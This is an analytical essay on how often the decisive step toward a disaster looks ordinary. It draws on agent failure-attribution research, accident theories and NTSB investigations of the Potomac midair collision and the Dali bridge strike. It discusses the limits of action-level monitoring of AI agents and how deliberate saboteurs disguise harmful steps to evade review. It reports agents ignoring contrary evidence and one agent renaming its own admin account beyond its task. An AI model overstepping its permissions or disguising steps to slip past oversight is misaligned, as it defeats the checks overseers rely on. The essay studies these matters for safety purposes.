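# How often the decisive step toward disaster looks ordinary when it is taken

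## What the question asks and how it can be answered

After an accident, a security breach or a fraud, investigators can usually name an action without which the harm would not have happened. It is harder to tell whether anyone could have known at the time that the action was dangerous. In an invented example, an administrator at a small firm runs a command every morning to delete files that have been in a shared scratch folder for thirty days. The administrator has done this a thousand times, and nobody has ever missed a file. One morning the folder holds the only surviving copy of the firm's customer ledger, and the usual command deletes it.

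### The counterfactual test

The deletion was a *decisive step*, meaning that the disaster would not have followed if someone had done it correctly or not done it at all. Lawyers call this but-for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the US Supreme Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Accident investigators cannot repeat a flight with one thing changed, so they judge what contributed to a crash by probability. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's glossary, *Investigation report terminology*, an event or condition is a contributing factor if the accident would probably not have happened without it, where "probable" means 66 percent or more. The bureau also counts anything that made the harm worse or brought about another contributing factor. A worn part can qualify as easily as an action, so counting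 contributing factors does not show how many decisive steps there were.

With AI agents the test comes closer to an experiment. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and reads the results. It can leave a complete log, and engineers can restart many agents from the middle of a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the test a formal version. Write τ for the *trajectory*, the full sequence of an agent's actions and of what it saw in return during one task. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the task failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the action that agent i took at step t with a correct one, and call the resulting trajectory τ^(i,t). The step is decisive when the replacement turns failure into success:

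$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1-Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr)=1$$

The product is 1 only if the original run failed and the corrected one succeeded; in every other case it is 0. Several steps may qualify, in which case Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

$$(i^*,t^*)=\arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

Whether correcting a step rescues a failed run depends largely on what happens after that step. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions change so that they too are correct. *ReCast* (2026), a method for ranking the steps of a failed run, reruns the system from the corrected step, and the system may make new mistakes. Suppose an agent makes one fatal mistake and would make a second one ten steps later even if the first were corrected. Correcting the first mistake rescues the run under Zhang and colleagues' approach but not under *ReCast*.

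Rerunning also introduces chance, because a language model can act differently each time. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), a study of how to train agents, therefore runs two equal batches of continuations, one that keeps the error and one that undoes it, all with the same limit on remaining steps. If at least half of the runs that keep the error still succeed, the error was recoverable. If at most a quarter of them succeed, and at least half of the runs that undo the error do, it was irreversible but avoidable. Everything else counts as ambiguous. The lost ledger is easy to classify because no continuation brings it back. Many real steps would presumably be ambiguous.

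### One disaster, several decisive steps

A month before the deletion, an analyst who was short of disk space moved the ledger into the scratch folder, as people at the firm often did with large files. Two weeks later the backup disk, which held all the old copies, died and set off an alert. The firm's rules required a technician to replace the disk before clearing the alert, but the technician just switched the alert off. The dead disk was a *latent condition*, a fault already in the system that does harm only when combined with a later action.

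If any one of these three actions had not been taken, the firm would still have its ledger. The move came first, the deletion came last, and silencing the alert most deserves blame. Whether the decisive step looked ordinary depends on which action counts as decisive. The deletion certainly looked ordinary and the move probably did, but silencing the alert did not.

Events often have more than one but-for cause. The US Supreme Court gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each lapse is a but-for cause because the collision would not have happened without it. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason found that large industrial disasters also came from many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient".

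One way to choose the decisive step is to take the earliest. This is simple in a log, which has a first step, but an accident has no clear starting point. In the ledger case, somebody set the analyst's disk quota, and somebody else decided that the firm should have a scratch folder. Rasmussen pointed out in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that how far back an analysis goes depends on a pragmatic stop rule. Other rules for choosing the step give different answers. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) breaks ties in favour of the first point that blocks recovery. In the ledger case that is the deletion, since anyone could have moved the file back until that morning. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each qualifying step explains the failure. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) concludes that researchers have no unified definition of what they are trying to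 identify.

The choice changes results in real logs too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the earliest fault behind the failure in each of 88 runs. Zhang and colleagues had already published a human-labelled decisive step for these runs. In 37 of them, the fault came before the labelled step, by a median of three steps. Usually the wrong assumption was already in the plan or a list of supposed facts, and an agent acted on it at the labelled step.

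When several events were each necessary for an outcome, people left to their own judgement tend to name the least expected one as the cause. *Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates this with a forest fire, which people blame on the lightning rather than the oxygen. An investigator with this habit will pick steps that looked unusual, and the resulting files will understate how often decisive steps looked ordinary.

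*The good, the bad, and the timely* (Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues, 2014) found that timing also affects which action people call the cause. Participants read about two employees, Alice and Zoe, and a computer that sends an email when both are logged in. When the two logged in at the same moment, 81.5 percent of participants said that both had caused the email. When Zoe logged in second, 40 percent named Zoe alone. This preference for the later person almost vanished if the earlier one had broken a company rule, even though the rule had nothing to do with the email. In the ledger case, a tendency to blame the last action would single out the deletion, the most ordinary step of all, while a tendency to blame rule-breaking would single out the silenced alert, so no single correction will fix both.

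Expert labelling does not reliably settle which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three screened experts, asked to mark the steps that caused each failure, differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports better agreement on the decisive step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the cases that Zhang and colleagues had labelled and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, in 9 cases because the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own potential fatal error. They also found that different single corrections could each repair the same failed run. Some of the disagreement therefore arises because more than one step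 can be a right answer, not because the experts were careless, and a study that counts ordinary-looking decisive steps has to say which of them it counted.

### Ordinary to whom?

Three descriptions of a step are easy to confuse. A step was *recognised* if someone said or recorded at the time that it was dangerous. It was *recognisable* if a competent reviewer with the information available at the time would have seen that it was dangerous, even if nobody objected. It was *ordinary-looking* if a reviewer could not have distinguished it, using the information that reviewer could see, from the many similar steps that end safely.

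Agents can miss most of the errors they had evidence to recognise. Of the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure surfaced. Agents acted on it in 7 runs. In 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on, and in 41 the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. Some of this evidence appeared only after the faulty step, so it could not have made the step recognisable when it was taken. The evidence was already present when the error was introduced in 32 runs, about a third of the 95. The counts of 68 and 32 both rest on a language model's annotations, and no person has yet checked a sample of them.

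Whether a step looks ordinary depends on how much the reviewer sees. In the ledger case, a reviewer who sees only the action sees a command to delete old files from a scratch folder, and has no reason to object. A reviewer who also sees the context, meaning the current task and the current state of whatever the action affects, can list the folder and will find a customer ledger among the old files. This reviewer has a reason to ask about the deletion, but doesn't know whether the firm has another copy. A reviewer who sees the whole history also knows that the backup disk failed and that nobody replaced it.

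The history has to stop at the moment of the action. When the analyst moved the ledger, the backup disk was still working, so even a reviewer with every record in the firm would have found little to worry about. Picking the earliest decisive step will therefore tend to turn up steps that looked harmless to everyone, simply because less had gone wrong by then. Investigators also have to guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once they know it happened.

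Wang and colleagues describe a log in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Administrators rename accounts all the time, so a reviewer who saw only the renaming would be unlikely to question it. In context it looks very strange, because the task didn't call for renaming an account.

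### Four signs in the record

Investigators can check a record for four indirect signs of how a step looked to a reviewer. They need these signs because nobody can go back and ask the reviewer.

An objection made at the time is the most direct evidence that a step did not look ordinary, because it shows that someone recognised the danger. The lack of a recorded objection is weaker evidence, because people can voice doubts without writing them down. Investigators also search the files for warnings more thoroughly after a disaster than anyone does after a project that went well.

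When a step breaks a rule, as the technician's silencing of the alert did, it is recognisable to anyone who knows the rule and can see the breach. But if technicians at the firm silence alerts every week and nothing happens, the breach does little to distinguish the fatal occasion from the harmless ones.

Alarms have the same weakness. An alarm that sounded before the step is good evidence of danger only if it seldom sounds at other times.

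That leaves the count of how often the same action had ended safely, which bears most closely on whether the step looked ordinary. ATSB's *Analysis checklists* (2020) point investigators in this direction by prompting them to identify which parts of a sequence were consistent with normal operation and which expected events were missing. The count depends on how the action is described. The administrator had deleted old scratch files a thousand times but had never deleted the only copy of the ledger. The final command fits both descriptions, so the count could be a thousand or zero. The sensible description is the one the reviewer could have given at the time, so the count also differs from one reviewer to another.

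### What disaster files leave out

Suppose someone applies these signs to a hundred disasters and finds that the decisive step looked ordinary in eighty. It would be a mistake to conclude that ordinary-looking steps are dangerous. The files show how often decisive steps looked ordinary. A reviewer facing an ordinary-looking step wants to know how often such steps prove decisive. With D for "decisive" and O for "ordinary-looking", Bayes' rule connects the two:

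$$P(D\mid O)=\frac{P(O\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(O)}$$

The disaster files supply only P(O | D), the probability that a decisive step looked ordinary when it was taken. Other sources have to supply P(O), the share of all actions that look ordinary, and the *base rate* P(D), the share of all actions that are decisive steps.

In an invented example, an organisation takes a million actions in a year, of which 990,000 look ordinary and 10,000 look odd. Ten of the million are decisive, and 8 of those 10 look ordinary. An ordinary-looking action then has about 1 chance in 124,000 of being decisive, and an odd-looking one has 1 chance in 5,000. Although most of the disasters begin with an ordinary-looking step, an odd-looking step is about 25 times as likely to begin one.

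This problem is especially clear in the research on agents. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept only failed runs, and all but a few of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied come from that collection. Successful runs may contain just as much ignored contrary evidence. If they do, a reviewer who halted an agent at every contradiction would halt nearly every run. Transport investigators study a slightly broader set of events because they also examine incidents, which the ATSB defines as events that had the potential to cause harm. But somebody has to notice an incident, and uneventful deletions produce no file. Agent logs are more promising because a developer can keep the logs of safe runs as easily as those of failures.

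### Checking one action at a time

*Action-level review* means having a person or a program check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. The *miss rate* is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions the reviewer blocks.

In the invented organisation, a reviewer who blocks every odd-looking action stops 2 of the 10 decisive steps. The miss rate is 80 percent, and the false-alarm rate is about 1 percent, or roughly 10,000 harmless actions blocked in a year. Being stricter would help little, because the other 8 decisive steps look to this reviewer exactly like 989,992 harmless actions. Blocking all 8 would mean blocking everything, and blocking a random share of these actions would catch only about that share of the 8. More information could help, such as a listing of the folder or the news that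 the backup disk is dead. How often decisive steps looked ordinary, and to which reviewer, therefore limits what action-level review can catch without blocking too many harmless actions, and indicates what a reviewer would need to see to do better.

More information has to reach a reviewer who can use it, and both language models and people struggle to pick the decisive step out of a complete log, even when they know the run failed. Wang and colleagues give a rough first estimate of what different controls might achieve. Their annotator concluded that an independent judge reading the evidence the agent had ignored could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 failed runs, compared with 31 for human review and 30 for a policy enforced while the agent runs. Nobody has rerun the tasks with those controls in place, and the judge's false-alarm rate is unknown because there are no successful runs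 for comparison.

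## What theories of accidents predict about the decisive step

Since the 1970s, accident researchers have tried to explain why competent people take a step that wrecks a plant or sinks a ship. Most of their theories imply that the step looked ordinary to whoever took it. The theories differ on why, and therefore on who else could have seen the danger.

### Faults that combine

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where over half the reactor core melted. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a new safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back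 the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and made things worse.

Perrow thinks accidents caused by combinations of failures are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not anticipate. The other is tight coupling, where there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In the pure case, which Perrow calls a system accident, no designer, manager or operator does anything seriously wrong. No reviewer could then recognise the decisive step, because nobody yet knows that the failures can combine.

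But Perrow also says that system accidents are rare. Far more accidents come from preventable component failures. Perrow excludes the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger from the theory because all three involved large mistakes that people could clearly have avoided. Normal accident theory therefore predicts an unrecognisable decisive step in only a small share of disasters.

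James Reason's theory covers many more. It separates latent conditions from active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots and control-room staff. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason holds that the specific form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but that people can find and fix latent conditions beforehand. In the ledger case, nobody could have predicted which deletion would do the damage, but an audit would have found the dead backup disk.

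An act nobody could have foreseen may still look odd when it happens. In the 1990 paper, Reason calls the vast majority of unsafe acts unforeseeable and adds that some are "quite bizarre". At Chernobyl the operators switched off one safety system after another, which a competent observer in the room could have questioned. Reason's theory covers what planners can list in advance and does not address what a reviewer would notice at the time.

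### Dangers that people get used to

In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner called the years before a disaster the incubation period, when events that contradict an organisation's beliefs about its hazards pile up without anyone acting on them. His earlier paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features. Institutions held rigid beliefs, neglected complaints from outsiders, and let "decoy" problems distract them from the real danger. On this account, a step can look ordinary to everyone inside an organisation while people outside it recognise the danger.

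Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained how insiders can lose sight of a danger they had identified themselves. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) looks back on a study, published as a book in 1996, of the decisions that led to the Challenger launch. After some shuttle flights, engineers found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. They first treated the damage as a sign of possible danger, then analysed it and classed it as an acceptable risk. That decision set a numerical standard, and the next safe flight made it a precedent. Over the years the engineers accepted more and more damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*.

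The engineers' evidence was ambiguous. Some signals were mixed, because several clean flights would follow a damaged one. Others were weak, because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, or so frequent that they seemed routine. Senior reviewers saw less of this evidence. Arguments that took a day and thick packets of charts at the lowest level of review were cut to ten minutes and two pages by the top level. Summarising had removed the contradictory data, so the decision looked more ordinary to the people with the most authority to stop it.

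In *System Effects*, Vaughan notes that NASA always halted flights to repair faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, and that a long slide toward disaster gives people more chances to intervene. Reviewers who read only the last few decisions will find a series of precedents, so they would need to read the file from the beginning to find the moment when the damage still worried people.

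### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why work tends to become less safe even when nobody decides to take more risk. In his model, every possible way of doing a job is a point in a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically past the first boundary, the workload is more than staff will accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third.

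Within these boundaries people have a good deal of freedom, and they keep changing their methods to suit local conditions. Rasmussen compares these small changes to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. Two pressures, which he calls gradients, give the motion a direction. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both move the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they last.

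The drift is hard to notice because its benefits are easier to see than the loss of safety. Reason observed that feedback about production is rapid and clear, while feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive. For example, people who take a shortcut can see that it saves an hour, but not that it reduces the safety margin.

An invented example shows why the step that crosses the boundary looks like the one before it. A maintenance team spends 60 minutes on a weekly check, which will stop catching serious faults if it ever falls to 40 minutes, a limit nobody knows. Each week the team has a 60 percent chance of cutting a minute and a 40 percent chance of adding one. The check shrinks by an average of 0.2 minutes a week, so it reaches the limit after about 100 weeks, with roughly 60 cuts and 40 additions. The decisive cut, from 41 minutes to 40, is the same size as all the earlier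 cuts, which did no harm. A reviewer who compares each check with the previous week's sees only a one-minute change, and would need the original schedule to see that a third of the check has gone.

The safety boundary can also move. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence, so breaching one has no visible effect. Rasmussen points out that how far one person can safely go therefore depends on which defences others have already weakened. If a second team quietly drops its inspection, the shortest safe check for the first team might rise from 40 minutes to 50. A 45-minute check that was safe last week would then be dangerous, although the first team has changed nothing. The ledger deletion became dangerous in the same way.

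Rasmussen's main illustration is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open. Different people had made decisions about the ship's design, loading, passenger numbers and timetable. Each was trying to save money in their own part of the operation, and none could see the whole operation. After enough such decisions, Rasmussen writes, "a quite normal variation in somebody's behaviour" can trigger the accident.

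### Warnings that somebody had

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study management, argue that many disasters were foreseeable and that leaders failed to act. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* defines a predictable surprise as an event that surprises an organisation or nation that had the information needed to anticipate it. According to West's *Best In Brief*, a summary of an article by Bazerman and Watkins, preventing such surprises requires recognising a threat, giving it priority and mobilising a response. When an organisation fails at either of the last two stages, someone has already recognised the danger. Tuck School of Business' *Why Smart Executives Fail* describes the same pattern at companies such as Motorola and Rubbermaid, where executives knew what was happening and chose to do little about it.

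In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins applied this argument to Perrow's central example, arguing that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, explain the accident. In 1977 a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to change its instructions to operators, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island in time. That engineer would have recognised cutting back the water as the decisive step, though it looked ordinary to the operators who did it.

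This example is strong evidence against the idea that nobody could have known, but it is harder to say how typical it is. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives Bazerman and Watkins's four-part definition, which first requires that at least some people are aware of the problem. Every case in a collection of predictable surprises will therefore include people who knew, so the collection cannot show how many disasters happened without anyone knowing of the problem.

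People can also be aware of a problem without recognising the step that leads to disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some people argued that the attacks looked foreseeable only in hindsight. The political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) replied with the public record, in which the director of the CIA had named terrorism among the top threats to the United States every year from 1994 to 2001. Officials had recognised the general threat, but an airport screener could not use a warning repeated every year to identify dangerous passengers, so the decisive step toward a predictable surprise can still look ordinary.

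Much of the disagreement is therefore about which action to examine. Rasmussen looks at the last step, while Bazerman and Watkins look at the long failure to fix a known problem. In the ledger case, Rasmussen's description fits the deletion, and theirs fits the failure to replace the dead disk.

### Steps chosen because they look ordinary

None of these theories of accidents covers people who intend to cause harm. Turner's definition of a disaster, as given in UNESP's teaching slides *A incubação dos desastres*, requires the consequences to be unintended. In fraud, sabotage and hacking, the culprit can choose a step because it looks ordinary.

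Suppose the analyst at the small firm had wanted to destroy the ledger. Moving it into the scratch folder and waiting thirty days would have worked, provided the backups were gone. The log would show the same two actions as in the accident, and only the analyst's intention would differ.

Better checking affects harmful steps that look ordinary by accident differently from those disguised on purpose. If the firm starts searching the scratch folder for files with "ledger" in the name before each deletion, it will catch many accidental losses, because nobody is trying to evade the search. But a saboteur who learns of the search will rename the file. A reviewer's miss rate for accidents is therefore a poor guide to their miss rate for deliberate harm.

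After an accident, outside investigators can see misconduct in actions that were normal procedure to the people involved. Vaughan began the NASA study expecting to find misconduct, because the official inquiry had reported rule violations. Vaughan then examined the three most controversial of these reported violations and found that all three complied with NASA's rules.

### Can the theories be wrong?

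Drift is suspiciously easy to find after an accident. Rasmussen says that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator can always find a departure from them. Most organisations are also under pressure to cut costs. Rasmussen also says that if somebody had prevented the trigger, something else would very likely have caused the accident at some other time. No observation could refute that claim, because it has no time limit.

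Perrow also complains that nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. As an example of hindsight, he cites a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that government inspectors declared very safe shortly before a gas leak and called an accident waiting to happen afterwards.

Theorists also explain some of the same disasters differently. Rasmussen attributes Bhopal and Chernobyl to gradual migration toward danger, Reason to latent failures, and Perrow to large, avoidable mistakes. Agreement between theorists adds little independent support, because Reason developed the Swiss cheese model during intense debates in which the ideas of Rasmussen, Perrow and Turner were circulating, as Larouzee (2020) shows in *Good and bad reasons*.

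The criticism that these theories can explain anything is therefore fair when someone uses them to explain a single accident. It is weaker when a theory includes a claim that could turn out false. Reason said, for example, that the idea of latent failures would be untenable if people could identify them only in retrospect. He also cited a study that compared safe and unsafe companies, matched on other variables. The best predictor of safety was top management's concern for it, and the second best was an effective safety information system. A study like that can count against a theory because it includes companies where nothing went wrong.

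The theories imply different patterns, but none of the theorists wrote in terms of the four signs from the previous section, so the predictions below are inferences.

| Account | Objection | Rule broken | Alarm | Earlier safe repeats | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | From outsiders, dismissed | Seldom; the accepted precautions were inadequate | Misread, or about a decoy | Many | Nobody outside had complained |
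| System accident | None | None serious | Sounds, but misleads | Many for each part, none for the combination | Somebody had described the combination |
| Latent conditions | Rarely about the final act | Often | Faulty or switched off | Varies | Audits cannot find the faults beforehand |
| Normalisation of deviance | Early, then fading | No, as insiders read the rules | Frequent and routine | Many, used as precedents | Insiders knew they were breaking rules |
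| Drift to the boundary | Few | Yes, but so did earlier safe steps | Silent while other defences hold | Many, each close to the last | The final step was far larger than earlier ones |
| Predictable surprise | Yes, and it reached someone able to act | Either | Repeated and ignored | Varies | No warning was specific enough to act on |
| Deliberate disguise | None | None visible | None | Many, which the culprit imitates | Culprits use odd steps when ordinary ones would work |

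A long run of safe repeats is consistent with several of these theories, so it does little to help us choose between them. Objections are more informative if investigators record who made them, when, and whether they concerned the step itself or only a general problem.

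## What single accident investigations show

The official reports on some well-known accidents record who objected to a step, when they objected and what else they could see at the time. Four of these accidents are the 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport, the 2024 Baltimore bridge collapse, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and the 1986 Challenger disaster. In each, several steps could be called decisive, and some looked much more ordinary than others.

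### Two approvals near Reagan National

On the evening of January 29, 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The timeline below comes from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

The air traffic controller twice approved the helicopter crew's request for *visual separation*. Under this procedure, a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. Otherwise, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

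| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 290 | The controller asks the airliner, which is heading for runway 1, to land on runway 33 instead |
| 260 | The controller clears the airliner to circle to runway 33, which will take it across the helicopter's route |
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about the airliner, 6.5 nautical miles away. The instructor pilot reports seeing it and asks for visual separation. The controller approves |
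| 26 | An automatic conflict alert starts in the tower |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter has the airliner in sight |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter presses a radio switch and blocks most of the instruction |
| 15 | The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves. The aircraft are 0.84 nautical miles apart |
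| 6 | The instructor pilot tells the other pilot to come left, guessing that this is why the controller asked |
| 1 | The airliner's crew see the helicopter |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 278 feet above sea level |

The first approval looked ordinary from the tower. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, in which the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis, describes visual separation as the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart at the airport whenever the weather allowed. The airliner was still far away, and a qualified pilot had just said he could see it.

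The pilot had probably picked out the wrong airplane. Five were approaching from the south, between 3 and 20 miles from the helicopter, and through night vision goggles they looked like a tight cluster of lights. He replied almost at once, and the controller heard only a routine answer. He never pointed the airliner out to the other pilot, although the crew had discussed other traffic earlier in the flight. Radio interference had also cut the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew missed a clue that this airliner would leave the line for runway 1.

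Controllers at the airport routinely approved visual separation and had done so safely many times before. But in the year before the accident, only 5 to 7 percent of northbound arrivals landed on runway 33. One Army pilot told the NTSB that in about 200 flights along helicopter Route 4, he had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Whenever he neared the approach path, the tower had told him to hold until the airliner had passed. Other Army and Coast Guard pilots also remembered such holds. Letting a helicopter continue along Route 4 while an airliner circled to runway 33 may therefore have been fairly unusual, and a reviewer who knew this could have asked why there was no hold. However, the pilots gave these accounts after the crash, and no written procedure required a hold.

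The second approval looked much less ordinary. An alert was sounding, and the aircraft were less than a mile apart and closing at about 200 knots, which left 15 seconds to avoid a collision. The controller later said that the helicopter was "way closer" to the airliner than it was supposed to be. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules called for a safety alert that gave the other aircraft's position and told the pilot to climb, descend or turn. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed that crew to avoid the collision. A reviewer could have recognised that this approval was dangerous, but would have had to do so very quickly.

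The alert alone would not have been enough for the controller to recognize how serious this conflict was. It was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and a radar replay of the last 18 minutes shows that it went off five separate times. Homendy cites research covering 607 alerts at 22 air traffic facilities, which found that between 81 and 87 percent of such alerts are a nuisance. The system also presents mild and severe conflicts in the same way. This alert differed in the distance between the aircraft, which the controller had to work out from the radar screen.

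The NTSB thinks the controller was probably relying on *expectation-driven processing*. People handle familiar routines quickly and with little effort, but they are slower to notice a departure from them. The pilot had said he would stay clear of the airliner, and this arrangement had worked many times before. The controller was also busy, handling 12 aircraft about 90 seconds before the collision, and asking the helicopter crew a question took less thought than composing a safety alert.

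This account is plausible, but the NTSB inferred it from research on attention and from the order of the radio calls, because nobody can measure afterwards what the controller was thinking. It also applies mainly to the controller on the radio. An assistant controller was there partly to watch for conflicts, but was writing down helicopter movements when the alert sounded. Someone watching only these two aircraft would have had the same alert and the same distances on the screen, without other traffic to manage.

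Another possible decisive step came earlier that day, when a supervisor gave one controller both the helicopter and airliner positions. The supervisor on duty that evening kept them combined, although the tower had enough staff to separate them. The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the crash and thought about asking for help, but a helicopter then left the area and he didn't ask. His interview is the only record of that doubt. The NTSB says only that the helicopter "might" have received a better warning if a second controller had been handling it, so this step passes the counterfactual test less clearly than the second approval does.

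### A route beneath the approach path

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed first a much older decision by the FAA to place Route 4 so close to the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank of the river at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. Farther from the bank, the gap was smaller. The permitted errors in the helicopter's altimeter could add up to more than 100 feet. Anyone who compared these figures would have seen that a helicopter could reach an airliner's height while its crew believed they were obeying the limit.

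The NTSB examined 523 helicopter flights on the stretch of Route 4 that included the accident site, and 260 of them exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 4,067 occasions on which an airplane and a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 on which they came within 500 feet. A different system, which defined close encounters more loosely, counted an average of 390 close encounters a month around the airport from late 2021 to the end of 2024. The FAA had access to all these data before the accident but had not used them to look for this danger.

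At most one of the 4,067 encounters ended in a collision, so a controller who gave an approval expecting the encounter to end safely would almost always have been right. But encounters kept happening along the route, and a map of them shows a cluster where the accident happened. A reviewer could have found the danger by looking at years of flights together, even though each flight was uneventful on its own.

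Some controllers at the airport's tower had recognised the danger. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. The group later asked the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are for ground traffic.

The evidence is stronger for the proposal to change the chart than for the proposal to move the route. An FAA manager confirmed under questioning that the agency had received the chart request. The NTSB could not obtain any documents about the requests to move the route, so the evidence for them is what members of the group remembered after the crash. Both objections concern the decision to keep the route, so we can't learn from them how it looked to the people who first drew it.

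Army pilots who flew the route generally did not share the controllers' concern. Most of those the NTSB interviewed believed that staying at or below the published altitude would keep them clear of airliners landing on runway 33. One pilot, who had flown the Washington routes about 1,000 times, called this the common assumption. Experience did not correct the belief because every safe flight was consistent with it.

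### A loose wire on the Dali

Early on March 26, 2024, the container ship Dali lost power as it left Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later. The bridge collapsed and six highway workers died. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge*, the power failed because of a loose signal wire. Somebody had fitted the wire's label band in the wrong place, which stopped the end of the wire from going fully into its connector. The NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025) explains that the poor connection caused a circuit breaker to open unexpectedly.

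WorkBoat reported that the wire dated from the ship's construction about ten years earlier. The NTSB's chairwoman called it "One wire, among thousands". None of the four signs would have drawn attention to it. No objection or alarm is known, and the connection had presumably carried its signal for most of a decade. Fitting the band badly was a mistake, but it may not have broken a written rule. After the accident, the NTSB asked the shipbuilder to add the correct method to its procedures and the connector's maker to warn customers about misplaced bands.

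Even so, the fault was detectable. The NTSB criticised the lack of specific guidance for inspecting such connections, and recommended that the ship's operator check them with infrared cameras, which can reveal a poor connection by its heat. A camera might have picked out the wire before the accident, although nobody can say whether it would have been warm on the day of an inspection. To the naked eye it looked like all the others in the cabinet, and after the accident investigators had to remove the breaker, take the wires out of the connector and put the metal tip of one under a microscope.

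The day before the accident, the crew took another step that may have been decisive. After the Dali lost power twice in port, they switched the ship's supply to a second transformer with its own breakers, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2024. The loose wire belonged to one of those breakers. If the crew had stayed with the transformer they had been using for months, the wire would presumably not have mattered that night. Switching to a spare after a power failure looks ordinary, and even prudent. The two blackouts had other causes, so they gave the crew no reason to suspect this wire, though they were a warning about the ship's electrical system in general.

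A third step is now the subject of a criminal case. In May 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against a shoreside superintendent and two companies that operated the Dali. The ship had suffered a second blackout on its way to the bridge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Two corporations and one worker indicted over Key Bridge collapse*, prosecutors allege that the operators supplied the generators with fuel using a flushing pump that was not designed to restart by itself after a blackout. The prosecutors say that with the proper pumps the ship would have regained power in time to miss the bridge. Newsday reported that one of the companies, Synergy Marine, accused the department of turning an accident into a crime.

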